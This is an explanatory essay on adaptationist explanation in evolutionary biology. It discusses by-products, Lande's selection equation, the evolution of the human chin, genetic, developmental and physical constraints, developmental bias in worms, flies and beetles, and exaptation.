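Packing the cells more tightly enlarges the acid store and slows the movement of gas through the leaf, so it is hard to tell which effect matters by comparing species. A model can vary the two separately, and Leverett and colleagues report that Owen and Griffiths did this in an earlier simulation. The simulated plant took in more carbon dioxide at night when they enlarged the acid store, but slowing the gas did not noticeably change how much carbon dioxide it lost by day.

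The reason is that escaping gas must pass through the leaf tissue and then through the pores, and closed pores are by far the greater obstacle. If *g* is the conductance of the tissue (how easily it lets gas through) and *p* is that of the closed pores, the conductance of the whole route is

1 / (1/*g* + 1/*p*)

In *Clusia minor*, a species that partly uses this form of photosynthesis, Leverett and colleagues give *g* as 0.1 and *p* as at most 0.0004, in the same units. Halving *g* reduces the total by only 0.4 per cent. In *Kalanchoë daigremontiana*, with *g* at 0.053 and *p* at up to 0.0043, halving *g* reduces it by about seven per cent. This reduction is still small, but it makes the argument weaker for *Kalanchoë*. Tight packing is also a disadvantage whenever the leaf is taking in gas through open pores, because it slows the gas.

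The evidence in this case is stronger than the argument for calling it a "spandrel". Leverett and colleagues calculate the room for storage as the thickness of the tissue multiplied by the share of it that is not air. In one plant family, tissue half a millimetre thick has 0.45 units of cell volume with ten per cent air, and would have 0.30 with 40 per cent. At a given thickness, having more cell volume is the same thing as having less air. Nobody could change one without the other, even in a model, so it makes no sense to ask which of them selection favoured. The model separated two *effects* of the packing, storing acid and trapping gas. If Leverett and colleagues are right, tight packing is an adaptation for storage, and the slower movement of gas is a by-product.

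### How selection on one trait changes another

Breeding experiments show by-products of selection as they arise. Gould and Lewontin cite a calculation by the biologist Russell Lande, based on experiments with mice, showing that selection on body size alone also enlarges the brain. Brain size rises as body size to the power 0.35, so mice bred to be twice as heavy would have brains about 27 per cent heavier. Adults of a single warm-blooded species typically show a similar relationship, with a power between 0.2 and 0.4. Gould and Lewontin conclude that this relationship within species probably needs no adaptive explanation of its own. They think selection did set the steeper relationship between species, where the power is about 0.66.

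In 1979, the year of the spandrels paper, Lande also published the mathematics that biologists now use for such cases:

response = **G** × *β*

The response is the change in the average of each trait over one generation. *β* lists the selection gradients, each of which measures how strongly fitness rises or falls with one trait while the other measured traits stay the same. **G** is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A variance measures how much heritable variation a trait has, and a covariance measures how far the genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another. For two traits the equation becomes

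change in trait 1 = (variance 1 × *β*₁) + (covariance × *β*₂)

change in trait 2 = (covariance × *β*₁) + (variance 2 × *β*₂)

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. Selection favours larger values of the first trait and does not act directly on the second, with *β* = (0.2, 0). The first trait increases by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the second by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second trait evolves 60% as fast as the first, though it has no effect on fitness.

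A trait can even evolve against the selection on it. If selection weakly favours smaller values of the second trait, so that *β* = (0.2, −0.05), the second trait still increases by 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, because selection on the first trait affects it more than direct selection does.

A biologist who knows **G** can run the calculation backwards and recover the selection from the response:

*β* = **G**⁻¹ × response

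With the numbers of the first example, this gives

*β*₁ = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.2

*β*₂ = (0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

The calculation correctly shows that the second trait is a by-product. When biologists cannot run experiments, they use calculations like this to try to distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it.

But small errors in **G** can change the answer. If the biologist estimated the covariance as 0.5, she would find a gradient of about 0.03 on the second trait and conclude that selection favoured it, but an estimate of 0.7 would give about −0.04 and lead her to conclude that selection opposed it. Leaving out a trait is worse. If she had measured only the second trait, she would divide its response of 0.12 by its variance of 1 and get a gradient of 0.12, even though the response came entirely from selection on the trait she missed.

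### Testing the chin

The human chin was Gould and Lewontin's favourite example of a feature that biologists wrongly treat as a separate trait. No other living primate has a bony projection at the front of the lower jaw that extends beyond the teeth, and Neanderthals had at most a slight one. Biologists have proposed several uses for it. It might strengthen the jaw for chewing, and some studies find less strain in jaws that have one. But chewing also pulls the two sides of the jaw apart like a wishbone, and *What the heck are chins for?* cites work by James Pampush and David Daegling indicating that a jaw extending further forward makes this worse. Another idea is that the chin evolved with speech, though children learn to speak with mouths much smaller than an adult's. A third is that it attracts mates, but chins differ in shape between populations, which counts against a preference that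 all humans share. The by-product explanation is that the part of the jaw that holds the teeth shrank more than the base, leaving the base sticking out.

von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, applied Lande's mathematics to the question. They used 532 adult skulls with their lower jaws, from 15 species and subspecies of apes including humans, and took 46 distances between fixed points, 22 on the skull and 24 on the jaw. Nine of the jaw distances describe the region of the chin. They compared three hypotheses: that this region evolved by genetic drift, that selection acted on it directly, and that it changed as a by-product of selection on other parts of the skull and jaw.

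To test for drift, they first estimated the measurements of extinct common ancestors from those of living apes. They then calculated how far each descendant had moved from its ancestor, allowing for population size and the number of generations. Under drift alone, the result for 46 distances should average 46. On the branch from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees to living humans, it was about 120. Lower and higher estimates of population size gave about 94 and 154, still far too much change for drift. Something other than drift had changed the human skull and jaw in a consistent direction. This result concerns all 46 distances together, so it does not by itself rule out drift in the chin.

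Next, von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues ran the equation backwards to estimate the selection gradient on each distance. They called selection direct if the gradient differed significantly from zero and the distance had changed in the direction that selection favoured. They called it indirect if the gradient was significant but the distance had changed in the opposite direction. The nine chin distances divided evenly:

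| Distance | Selection favoured | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tooth-bearing part | Shorter | Shorter | Direct |
| Height of the jaw at the midline | Shorter | Shorter | Direct |
| Nerve opening on the side of the jaw to the bottom of the midline | Longer | Longer | Direct |
| Front teeth to the nerve opening | No clear effect | Shorter | No selection |
| Front of the front teeth to the inner ridge of the jaw | No clear effect | Shorter | No selection |
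| Nerve opening to the inner ridge | No clear effect | Shorter | No selection |
| Inner ridge to the bottom of the midline | Longer | Shorter | Indirect |
| Inner ridge to the back of the jaw's base | Longer | Shorter | Indirect |
| Back of the front teeth to the inner ridge | Longer | Shorter | Indirect |

Because only three of the nine distances showed direct selection, von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues concluded that the chin evolved largely as a by-product. They think the main causes were smaller front teeth and the skull changes that came with walking upright.

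### What three out of nine can show

Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues explain the label "indirect" in two ways. In their methods, they write that a trait which changes against its gradient has no relationship with fitness. In their discussion, they write that selection may have favoured change in one direction while selection on correlated traits moved the trait in the other. Only the second explanation fits Lande's equation. In the example with *β* = (0.2, −0.05), the second trait affects fitness, and it increases only because of selection on the first trait. The *change* in such a trait is a by-product, even though the trait itself was under selection. If "indirect" is understood this way, selection acted on six of the nine chin distances rather than three. For one of the six, the length from the inner ridge to the back of the jaw's base, the estimated selection was in the direction that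 von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues had predicted if the chin were an adaptation.

They did not detect selection on the other three distances, but this does not show that there was none. Their estimated gradient for the distance from the front teeth to the nerve opening is 47, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −101 to 195. That interval includes 173, the gradient on one of the distances they classify as directly selected.

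Three out of nine chin distances also means little without a comparison. In the same results, nine of the other 15 jaw distances meet the standard for direct selection, but only nine of the 22 skull distances do. The chin region's 33 per cent is therefore not very different from the skull's 41 per cent. If having only a minority of directly selected distances made the chin a by-product, the human skull would be one too, yet von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues explain the chin partly by selection on the skull.

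The estimates rest on three assumptions. One is that phenotypic covariances, which describe how the distances vary together among individuals whether or not the cause is genetic, can stand in for **G**. Measuring **G** requires data on how the traits of relatives resemble one another, and nobody has enough for most apes, so von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues used phenotypic covariances instead. Earlier studies have generally supported this substitution for bones and similar traits. But diet and chewing also affect how a jaw grows, and in the first two-trait example, an error of 0.1 in the covariance was enough to make selection seem to act on a trait that was not under selection.

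They also assumed a heritability of 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in each distance. This multiplies every gradient by the same number, so it does not affect which distances count as directly selected, but it does affect the test for drift. They call 0.4 the cautious choice, but by their formula, a lower heritability makes the measured change look larger. If the distances were fully heritable, the result for humans would fall from 120 to about 48, which is close to what drift would produce. Real skull measurements are not fully heritable, and on the main estimate of population size, the test still rejects drift at any heritability below about 0.7, so the conclusion probably holds.

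Finally, the analysis included no fossils. It reconstructs the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees from living apes, and its method assumes that traits change at random at the same rate on every branch, which the results for humans contradict. An earlier study by two of the same researchers let the rate vary and found much the same selection on the skull, but it did not include jaws. Without fossils, the analysis also treats all change since the split from chimpanzees as one step. Front teeth began to shrink early in that period, but the chin appeared only with modern humans. If selection acted on the chin itself in the last few hundred thousand years, averaging over the whole period could hide it.

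### Why the chin is not an accident

Nautilus' *Chins, the Evolutionary Accident Unique to Homo Sapiens* and Refractor's *Our chins appear to be an evolutionary side effect* both describe the chin as an accident. "Side effect" fairly describes the study's conclusion, but "accident" does not. Genetic drift is the closest thing to an accident in evolution, and von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues rejected drift for the human skull and jaw as a whole. A correlated response is no more accidental than the selection that causes it. In the first two-trait example, the expected change in the second trait is always 0.12.

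They also found direct selection on three of the nine chin distances they measured, and they suggest that the evolution of language may have sped up the uneven growth of the jaw. They did not measure how far the chin sticks out, because every distance had to exist in all 15 kinds of ape. That ruled out pogonion, the point anatomists use to mark the front of the human chin.

Supporters of the by-product explanation also disagree about what the chin is a by-product *of*. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues consider smaller teeth the most likely cause. *What the heck are chins for?* gives more weight to development before birth. The chin has its distinctive shape by about the eleventh week of pregnancy, long before chewing begins. Michael Coquerelle and his colleagues have proposed that upright posture narrows the throat of the fetus, and that the base of the jaw must grow quickly to keep the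 airway open. If so, selection for breathing may have favoured fast growth in the bone that forms the chin. Whether to call the chin a by-product would then depend on whether "the chin" means that bone or the way it sticks out.

### What counts as one trait

Biologists use the word "chin" for at least four things. Meneganzin, Ramsey and DiFrisco (2024), in *What is a trait?*, list them as a by-product of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, a lump of projecting bone, a raised shape like an upside-down T with a hollow on each side, and the angle between the front of the jaw and the line of the teeth. If any projecting bone counts as a chin, some Neanderthals and perhaps elephants have one, while some living people do not. Only modern humans have the upside-down T. Biologists can measure the angle in every ape, which makes it useful for tracing change, but it does not capture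 the T.

Meneganzin and colleagues separate three tasks that biologists often conflate: describing a trait, finding a way to detect or measure it, and justifying the decision to treat it as a real biological unit. The angle may be only a way of measuring the projection, as a thermometer measures temperature, in which case it is not an alternative account of what a chin is. A clear description of a feature, such as the upside-down T, may still not correspond to anything that evolved as a unit.

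Gould and Lewontin saw that the description can reverse the explanation. Humans resemble young apes in several ways, including their small faces, which suggests that human growth slowed down and kept juvenile features. A chin seems to contradict this if it is a separate thing, because young apes have none and it looks like an addition. If it is the result of two regions growing at different rates, the contradiction disappears. Both regions slowed, and the tooth-bearing one slowed more. (This still leaves open why the two regions slowed by different amounts.)

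The choice of traits also changes the mathematics. Let *a* be the length of the tooth-bearing part of the jaw and *b* the length of its base, so that the chin projects by *p* = *b* − *a*. Suppose that selection favours a shorter tooth-bearing part and nothing else, with a gradient of −0.2. A biologist who measures *a* and *b* will find gradients of −0.2 and 0, and will conclude that the projection is a by-product. Another biologist measures *p* and *b*. Since *a* = *b* − *p*,

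−0.2*a* = 0.2*p* − 0.2*b*

She finds a gradient of +0.2 on the projection and concludes that selection directly favoured a chin. The jaws and the selection are the same in both studies, and both biologists' arithmetic is correct. Putting all three lengths into one model would not settle the matter, because any two lengths determine the third, so **G** would have no inverse.

The question about causes that separates size from colour in Sober's toy also separates the two descriptions. The second biologist's gradient measures how fitness changes when the projection grows while the base stays the same, which can happen only if the tooth-bearing part shortens. The advantage that appears to come from the projection therefore comes from the shorter tooth-bearing part. If a chin itself helped, for instance by attracting mates, then lengthening the base alone would raise fitness, and the first biologist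 would find a positive gradient on *b*. Evidence from development also favours the first biologist's choice of traits, since the tooth-bearing part and the base of the jaw grow partly independently, while nobody has identified a separate process that controls the difference between them.

Biologists have no such evidence for most features, which makes the claim that selection explains most traits even harder to assess. Zhang's objection was that nobody can draw a fair sample of traits. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2024), in *Adaptationism and trait individuation*, add that the answer can depend on how biologists divide organisms into traits. Most traits may be adaptations if biologists count something as a trait only when selection has acted on it as a unit, but only because that definition excludes the rest, and by-products will be far more common if they count every feature that an anatomist can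 name. Even features of the same bone can have different explanations. DiFrisco and Ramsey suggest that the projecting bone of the chin may be a by-product, while its shape has probably undergone some sexual selection.

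## What constraints do to an adaptive explanation

Selection can spread only the variants that a population has, so an adaptive explanation depends on what the alternatives were. A constraint is anything that limits or biases those alternatives, or stops selection from spreading the best one to every member of the population. Constraints can come from how genes are inherited, how embryos develop, the body plan a species received from its ancestors, or the laws of physics. Selection is also limited in small populations, where genetic drift can outweigh a slight advantage.

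### The fittest type that cannot take over

The sickle-cell gene illustrates a genetic constraint. Suppose that people with one copy of the sickle allele have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.9 because of malaria, and people with two have 0.2 because of anaemia. (These numbers are only illustrative.) Let *q* be the frequency of the sickle allele, and suppose that people mate at random. A sickle allele then has a normal partner with probability 1 − *q* and another sickle allele as its partner with probability *q*, so the average fitnesses of the two alleles are

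sickle: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*q*

normal: (1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 1 = 1 − 0.1(1 − *q*)

They are equal when

*q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The sickle allele spreads below this frequency and declines above it. At the balance point, about 79 per cent of newborns have no sickle allele, 20 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Average fitness is 0.91, although it would be 1 if everybody had one copy.

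Selection cannot bring that about, because the fittest type does not breed true. If everybody in a generation had one copy, half of their children would have one copy, a quarter would have none and a quarter would have two, and the children's average fitness would be 0.78. An optimality model that only compared the three types would predict that everybody has one copy. That prediction would be wrong even though selection is the only force at work.

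Parker and Maynard Smith answered such cases by arguing that new mutations remove genetic constraints in the long run. For example, a chromosome that carried the normal and sickle versions side by side would pass both to every child who inherited it. If it always protected against malaria without causing anaemia, its bearers would be about 10 per cent fitter than the average person, and it would tend to spread. But the right mutation has to occur, and malaria has to persist until it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open empirical question whether such conditions hold often enough to justify optimality models.

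Other genetic constraints are easier to overcome. When selection spreads an allele quickly, it also spreads the alleles close to it on the chromosome, and the population may lose better versions of those neighbouring genes. Fitch (2012), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, considers this constraint fairly weak because chromosomes exchange segments, which can separate the genes, often within a few hundred generations. Like Dawkins, he thinks selection can also overcome the harmful side effects of genes that affect several traits.

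### Seven bones in the neck

Developmental constraints can last much longer. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, including the giraffe and the narwhal, which has almost no neck. Birds have between 13 and 25, with more in species with longer necks. Adding vertebrae seems a simple way to lengthen a neck, and some extinct marine reptiles evolved long necks that way. Fitch concludes that the length of the giraffe's neck is an adaptation for browsing on high leaves, but that the number of bones in it is not.

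He traces the number to the way embryos form a spine. Genes switch on and off in a regular rhythm as the embryo grows, and each cycle marks off another block of the tissue along its back that later forms the vertebrae. A mutation that changes the rhythm can affect the whole body, often fatally. Frietson Galis and colleagues found that unusual numbers of neck vertebrae are fairly common in human embryos that miscarry and in infants who die. The extra or missing bone may only be a sign of some other problem in development that causes these deaths.

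The few exceptions fit this account reasonably well. Three-toed sloths appear to have extra neck vertebrae, but these are chest vertebrae that have lost their ribs. In manatees and two-toed sloths, the change in number seems to accompany a wider change in the spine. It is still unclear why the number of neck vertebrae varies so much less in mammals than in birds.

Galis's finding also makes it harder to separate constraints from selection. Mammals with other numbers of neck vertebrae do arise, but they die early. Fitch calls this internal selection, because it does not depend on the environment the animal would have lived in. If the differences are heritable, the process meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. It still doesn't support an explanation of what seven vertebrae are good for in a giraffe, because the same process keeps the number at seven in a whale.

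### Local peaks and the laryngeal nerve

An inherited body plan can also make a better design hard to evolve. The left recurrent laryngeal nerve controls muscles in the voice box. It leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, travels down past the voice box into the chest, loops under the aorta and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long.

The usual explanation begins with fish, in which the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route behind one of the gill arteries. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved away from the head, and the nerve, still hooked behind its artery, grew longer. Each slight increase in length did little harm. To take the short route, the nerve would have to pass on the other side of the artery, which would require rearranging the embryo.

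Biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape, with similar designs close together. Suppose the nerve's present route has a fitness of 1, the direct route 1.01 and any intermediate arrangement 0.9. The population is then stuck on a local peak of the kind Wright described. The direct route is a higher peak, but selection removes the intermediate animals before their descendants can reach it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the fitness of giraffes with half-rerouted nerves. The explanation is convincing because it accounts for this particular detour and for its presence in mammals with short necks.

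However, a strange design can work better than it appears to. In the vertebrate eye, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it, whereas in an octopus's eye the detecting cells come first. Biologists have often cited the vertebrate arrangement as a design flaw. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues reported that Müller cells, which are long cells running through the retina, guide light through these layers like optical fibres. The layers therefore scatter less light than their position suggests.

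This weakens the claim that the retina is badly built, but it does not show that selection favoured putting the nerve cells in front. The eye may have inherited that arrangement, and selection may then have improved the Müller cells because the arrangement made light guides useful. The vertebrate eye still has a blind spot where the nerve fibres leave through the retina. To show that a design is poor, biologists need to compare its advantages and disadvantages with those of an alternative. To show that it persists because of a constraint, they also need evidence about why the alternative did not evolve.

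### Limits set by physics

Some alternatives are impossible for any organism. If an animal became twice as long, wide and tall without changing shape, its volume and weight would increase eightfold, but the cross-section of its leg bones would increase only fourfold, so each square centimetre of bone would carry twice the load. To keep that load the same, the bones would have to become about 2.8 times as thick instead of twice as thick. Selection might favour thicker bones or straighter legs, but no mutation can change how area and volume scale with length.

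Physical limits are the easiest constraints to treat as fixed in an optimality model. They are also hard to study by comparing species, because they apply to every lineage. Biologists can compare birds with mammals to see what happens when the number of neck vertebrae is free to vary, but they have to work out geometric limits by calculation.

### How population size limits selection

Even when a better variant exists and breeds true, selection may be too weak to spread it reliably. Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a new mutation will eventually spread through a population of *N* animals, each with two copies of the gene. If one copy of the mutation gives an advantage of *s* and two copies give twice as much, the chance is

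*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A neutral mutation has a chance of 1/(2*N*). Dividing *P* by this shows how much selection changes the odds. When *s* is small, the ratio is approximately

4*Ns* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

For an advantage of one in 100,000, 4*Ns* is 0.4 in a population of 10,000 and 40 in a population of 1,000,000. For an equally small disadvantage, *s* is negative. The formula gives these chances of spreading, compared with a neutral mutation:

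| Population | Advantage of 0.00001 | Disadvantage of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 times as likely | 0.8 times as likely |
| 1,000,000 | 40 times as likely | Practically never |

The formula also quantifies Wright's idea that drift can carry a small population off a local peak. An intermediate form with a disadvantage of 0.1 has about a 1 in 240 chance of taking over a population of ten, but almost no chance in a population of 100.

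The geneticist Michael Lynch used the effect of population size on selection to explain why the genomes of animals and plants contain so much seemingly unnecessary DNA, and Koonin builds on his work. In the enormous populations of most bacteria, even a few useless units of DNA are harmful enough for selection to remove, and their genomes consist mostly of genes that code for proteins. Some parasitic bacteria, however, accumulate broken genes. They probably go through periods when their populations are very small, as Lynch's explanation requires.

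Koonin also uses weak selection to explain how complexity can increase without being useful. Suppose a structure in the cell is built from many identical protein parts, all made from one gene. A mutation duplicates the gene. In a large population, selection would soon remove the spare copy, but in a small one it may persist. Each copy then suffers damage that the other can make up for, until neither can do the whole job alone. The organism now needs both genes to do what one gene did in its ancestors. The proteasome, which breaks down proteins in the cell, may have evolved this way, since the ancestral version has identical parts and the one in animals and plants has many different parts.

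Disabling either gene would harm the cell, so selection now preserves both. This does not show that selection favoured the change from one gene to two, though a biologist might conclude that it did. Koonin's account does not directly contradict earlier adaptationist arguments that only selection can build complex working structures, because the structure already worked before it became more complicated.

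Weak selection against each small defect can add up to strong selection for a general remedy. On the estimate given earlier, a single intron lowers fitness by about 25 in 100 million, but 100,000 introns in one genome would together lower it by about 2.5 in 100. A mutation that helped the cell tolerate errors in all of them could recover a sizeable part of that loss. Koonin therefore explains the cell's precise machinery for cutting out introns as an adaptation to defects that selection could not remove one by one.

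### Background or rival cause

Everyone in this dispute accepts that constraints exist, but they disagree about whether constraints explain traits or only limit the options available to selection. Those who use optimality models usually take the second view. When they find that they have assumed the wrong limit, they correct it and calculate a new optimum. They therefore treat the discovery of a constraint as a way to correct an adaptive explanation, not as a competing explanation.

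Critics answer that this leaves out much of what needs explaining. In 1985 Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias or limit on the variants that organisms produce, caused by how they develop. Such a constraint operates before selection has anything to act on. If development can produce only three of the ten forms a biologist can imagine, selection among the three cannot explain why the other seven are missing.

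In 1994 the philosopher Ron Amundson distinguished two kinds of constraint, which removes part of the disagreement. A constraint on *adaptation* keeps a population from reaching a better design, as when selection itself holds it on a local peak. A constraint on *form* keeps development from producing a design at all, whether or not it would be better. Optimality modelers mostly look for the first kind, and embryologists for the second. The distinction is not always sharp, because embryos with other numbers of neck vertebrae do form but seldom survive.

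It is also philosophically unclear how something that only prevents an outcome can be a cause. If causes must take part in a process or transfer energy, a variant that never arises causes nothing. But if a cause is anything that makes a difference, a constraint is a cause whenever evolution would have gone differently without it. Roger Sansom proposed in 2003 that biologists test for this by comparing lineages with and without the constraint. Long-necked birds have extra vertebrae and long-necked mammals do not, so by this test mammalian development helps explain the mammals' necks.

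Novick argues that the right explanation depends on whether the question compares the trait with available or unavailable alternatives. Selection is a good explanation of why giraffes have long necks rather than short ones, because ancestral giraffes' necks presumably varied in length. Why a giraffe has seven long neck vertebrae rather than 14 short ones is explained mainly by development, which is compatible with explaining the neck's length by selection.

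An adaptive explanation and an explanation by constraint compete when they address the same contrast. For example, giraffes might have seven neck vertebrae rather than eight because a neck with seven bends better, or because giraffes with eight would not have survived as embryos. The first explanation is unlikely, since whales also have seven and hardly bend their necks.

Novick also notes that some alternatives are unavailable because they never happened to arise, though they could have, and others because the organism's development cannot produce them. Only the second kind supports a developmental explanation, so biologists need evidence that a missing form was hard to produce, not just that nobody has seen it.

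Daniel Dennett thought the best way to find such limits was to assume optimal design and look for departures from it. As Fitch recounts, Dennett compared evolution to a strong chess player who secretly gives up certain moves. The opponent can work out the hidden rule only by comparing the player's moves with the best ones. Fitch objects that in chess we know the aim is to win, whereas biologists often disagree about what a trait is for. He adds that biologists can study embryos, which is like reading the hidden rule directly. He is right that studying embryos is better when possible, but Dennett's method can work too, as it did with the dung fly.

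### When some variants arise more often

Development can influence evolution without ruling anything out. Suppose that two mutations would each solve the same problem for an animal. The first arises nine times as often as the second, but gives an advantage of one per cent where the second gives two. A new mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so the rates at which successful mutations appear are in the ratio

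9 × 0.02 : 1 × 0.04 = 0.18 : 0.04

If such mutations are rare, the worse solution will evolve first in about 82 per cent of populations. Selection spreads whichever mutation succeeds, but the worse solution usually evolves first because mutations producing it arise more often. Biologists call this difference in frequency developmental bias when it results from how organisms develop.

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports that Salazar-Ciudad objects to the word "bias" because he thinks it is a mistake to imagine a range of possible forms and then be surprised that development doesn't produce them all. This is a useful warning against inventing alternatives. But "bias" has a clear meaning if it refers to how much more often random mutations produce some changes in the organism than others, which researchers can measure.

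The strongest recent evidence that bias directs evolution comes from nematode worms. Picao-Osorio, Bouleau and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of developmental bias explains divergent patterns of phenotypic evolution*, studied six cells involved in forming the vulva. The cell whose fate has evolved fastest is P3.p in one group of worms, *Caenorhabditis*, and the neighbouring cell P4.p in another, *Oscheius*. Within each group, differences in how strongly random mutations affect the six cells were enough to explain the pattern. Picao-Osorio and colleagues propose that the cells' sensitivity to a signal called Wnt has shifted from one position to the next. A slight disturbance can change a cell's fate when the signal it receives is already close to the level at which that fate switches.

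This resembles the comparison Sansom recommended, because the bias differs between the groups and evolution differs with it. Selection is still relevant. An earlier study of these worms, *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, points out that a trait may vary greatly under mutation and still not evolve if selection keeps removing the changes.

Fly wings are harder to interpret. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, measured wing shape in more than 900 species whose lineages began to separate about 185 million years ago. They compared the differences between families with two measures of bias, the effects of new mutations in one fruit fly species and the differences between the left and right wings of individual flies in another species. A fly's two wings share the same genes and environment,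 so differences between them come from random disturbances during growth. Families differed most in the directions in which wing shape varied most by either measure, with correlations of 0.89 for mutation and 0.87 for left-right differences.

Milocco and Uller (2026), in *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, offer a reason why the two measures of bias should agree. Suppose that a slight increase in some growth rate moves one wing vein twice as far as another. A mutation that raises this rate and a random disturbance that raises it will both move the veins in a ratio of two to one, even if one change is much larger. For small changes, an allele's average effect on a trait is approximately

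effect = sensitivity × change in the growth rate

The sensitivity is a property of the developing organism, so it does not depend on what causes the change. This is why differences between an organism's left and right sides can indicate what mutations will do.

It does not explain why whole families of flies should differ in the same directions. Rohner and Berger found three results that count against the obvious explanation, a shortage of variants. Mutation and drift alone should have produced about 10,000 times more divergence than they observed, so mutation had supplied far more variation than went into that divergence. Wings had also not evolved faster in the directions in which they varied most. Finally, they tested whether most mutations that alter wings might be useless because they also do harm elsewhere in the body. In 71 laboratory lines of flies, wing shape was unrelated to survival,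 lifespan, fertility, body size or speed of development, though they acknowledge that the experiment could have missed subtle effects.

Rohner and Berger think it more plausible that selection shaped both the wings and how they develop. If certain combinations of vein positions always worked better, selection could have favoured developmental systems in which mutations tended to produce those combinations. They suggest that selection for the right shape at each wing size may have contributed, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlations were still 0.82 and 0.79 after they removed the effect of size. Theorists disagree about how easily selection can reshape development in this way.

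Bias did not predict a much more recent change in dung beetles. People accidentally introduced the bull-headed dung beetle to the southeastern United States, where researchers first recorded it in the 1970s. As it spread north, the females evolved broader front legs, which they use to dig breeding tunnels. Rohner (2025), in *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, found that differences between a beetle's left and right legs predicted genetic variation within populations, but not how northern and southern populations differed or how the legs changed when beetles grew up at different temperatures.

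If bias worked mainly by limiting the supply of variants, it should matter most over short periods and less as new mutations accumulate. The beetles and flies show the opposite pattern, though the comparison is between different traits in different animals. If Rohner and Berger are right about the flies, a bias that now looks like a constraint on selection may be a result of earlier selection. A biologist could then correctly treat the bias as fixed when explaining a recent change in one species, but would still need an adaptive explanation of how it evolved.

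## Current use and historical origin

The reason a species keeps a trait may differ from the reason the trait first evolved. Gould and Lewontin criticized adaptationists for overlooking this difference. They joked in their abstract that male tyrannosaurs may have used their tiny front legs to titillate females, but that this would not explain why the legs shrank.

The idea that the legs helped the animal stand up also doesn't explain why they shrank, since longer legs would presumably have done that at least as well. A use might explain why the legs did not disappear altogether, but to explain why they shrank, a biologist has to find an advantage in shorter legs or some other cause.

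Gould and Lewontin's other example is Aztec human sacrifice. People often ate the victims' limbs, and in 1977 the anthropologist Michael Harner proposed that sacrifice arose because the Aztecs were chronically short of meat. Edward O. Wilson used Harner's explanation as a leading illustration of an inherited human tendency to eat meat. Another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, replied that sacrifice expressed Aztec beliefs about the cosmos and helped maintain social ranks and the payment of tribute between cities. Gould and Lewontin suspected that the Aztecs sacrificed people for these reasons and then made use of the bodies.

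The details count against Harner. Only people of high status ate the meat, and they already had enough. They ate only parts of the limbs, and many experts doubted that protein was scarce. If the practice had arisen from hunger, the meat should have gone to the hungry. These facts don't prove that Sahlins was right, but they show how to test a claim about origins by asking who received the supposed benefit and whether they needed it.

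### Exaptation

In *Exaptation* (1982), Gould and Vrba traced part of the confusion to the word "adaptation". Some biologists, including George Williams, used it only for traits that selection had built for their present role. Others, such as Walter Bock, used it for any trait that helps an organism survive and reproduce now, whatever its history.

Darwin had already described a trait whose current use differs from the reason it arose. The open seams between the bones of a young mammal's skull help the head pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have these seams too. Darwin concluded that the seams came from the way skulls grow, not as an adaptation for birth, and that mammals later took advantage of them.

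Gould and Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a trait that is useful now but that selection did not build for its current role. Selection may have built the trait for another use, or the trait may have arisen without being selected for anything, as a spandrel does. Biologists already called the first kind "preadaptation", though many disliked the word because it suggested that evolution plans ahead. Gould and Vrba thought biologists had neglected the second kind, and wrote that they would not have bothered with their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else.

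Their best animal example of the second source is the spotted hyena. The female has a clitoris as large as the male's penis, and a false scrotum. When two members of a clan meet, they stand side by side, facing opposite ways, and sniff each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred in 1972 that the female's organs had evolved for this ceremony. But the penis and clitoris develop from the same embryonic tissue, and high levels of male hormones make the female organs grow into the male form. Females are also larger than males and dominant over them, which may depend on the same hormones. Selection for large, dominant females could therefore have produced the organs as a by-product, and the hyenas could have started using them in greeting later.

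In 1979 Racey and Skinner found that male and female spotted hyenas have similar levels of these hormones. In the two other hyena species they studied, females have much lower levels than males, do not dominate them and lack the unusual organs. This fits Gould and Vrba's proposal, but they admitted that it also fits the reverse, in which selection favoured the organs for greeting and made females large and dominant as a side effect. Comparing these three species cannot show which came first, because each has either all of these features or none of them.

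### What feathers were for

Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, running dinosaur that was ancestral to birds and covered in feathers would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. Palaeontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs, and Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. A fossil species is rarely a direct ancestor of a living one, but if birds and their flightless relatives both had feathers, their common ancestor probably had them too.

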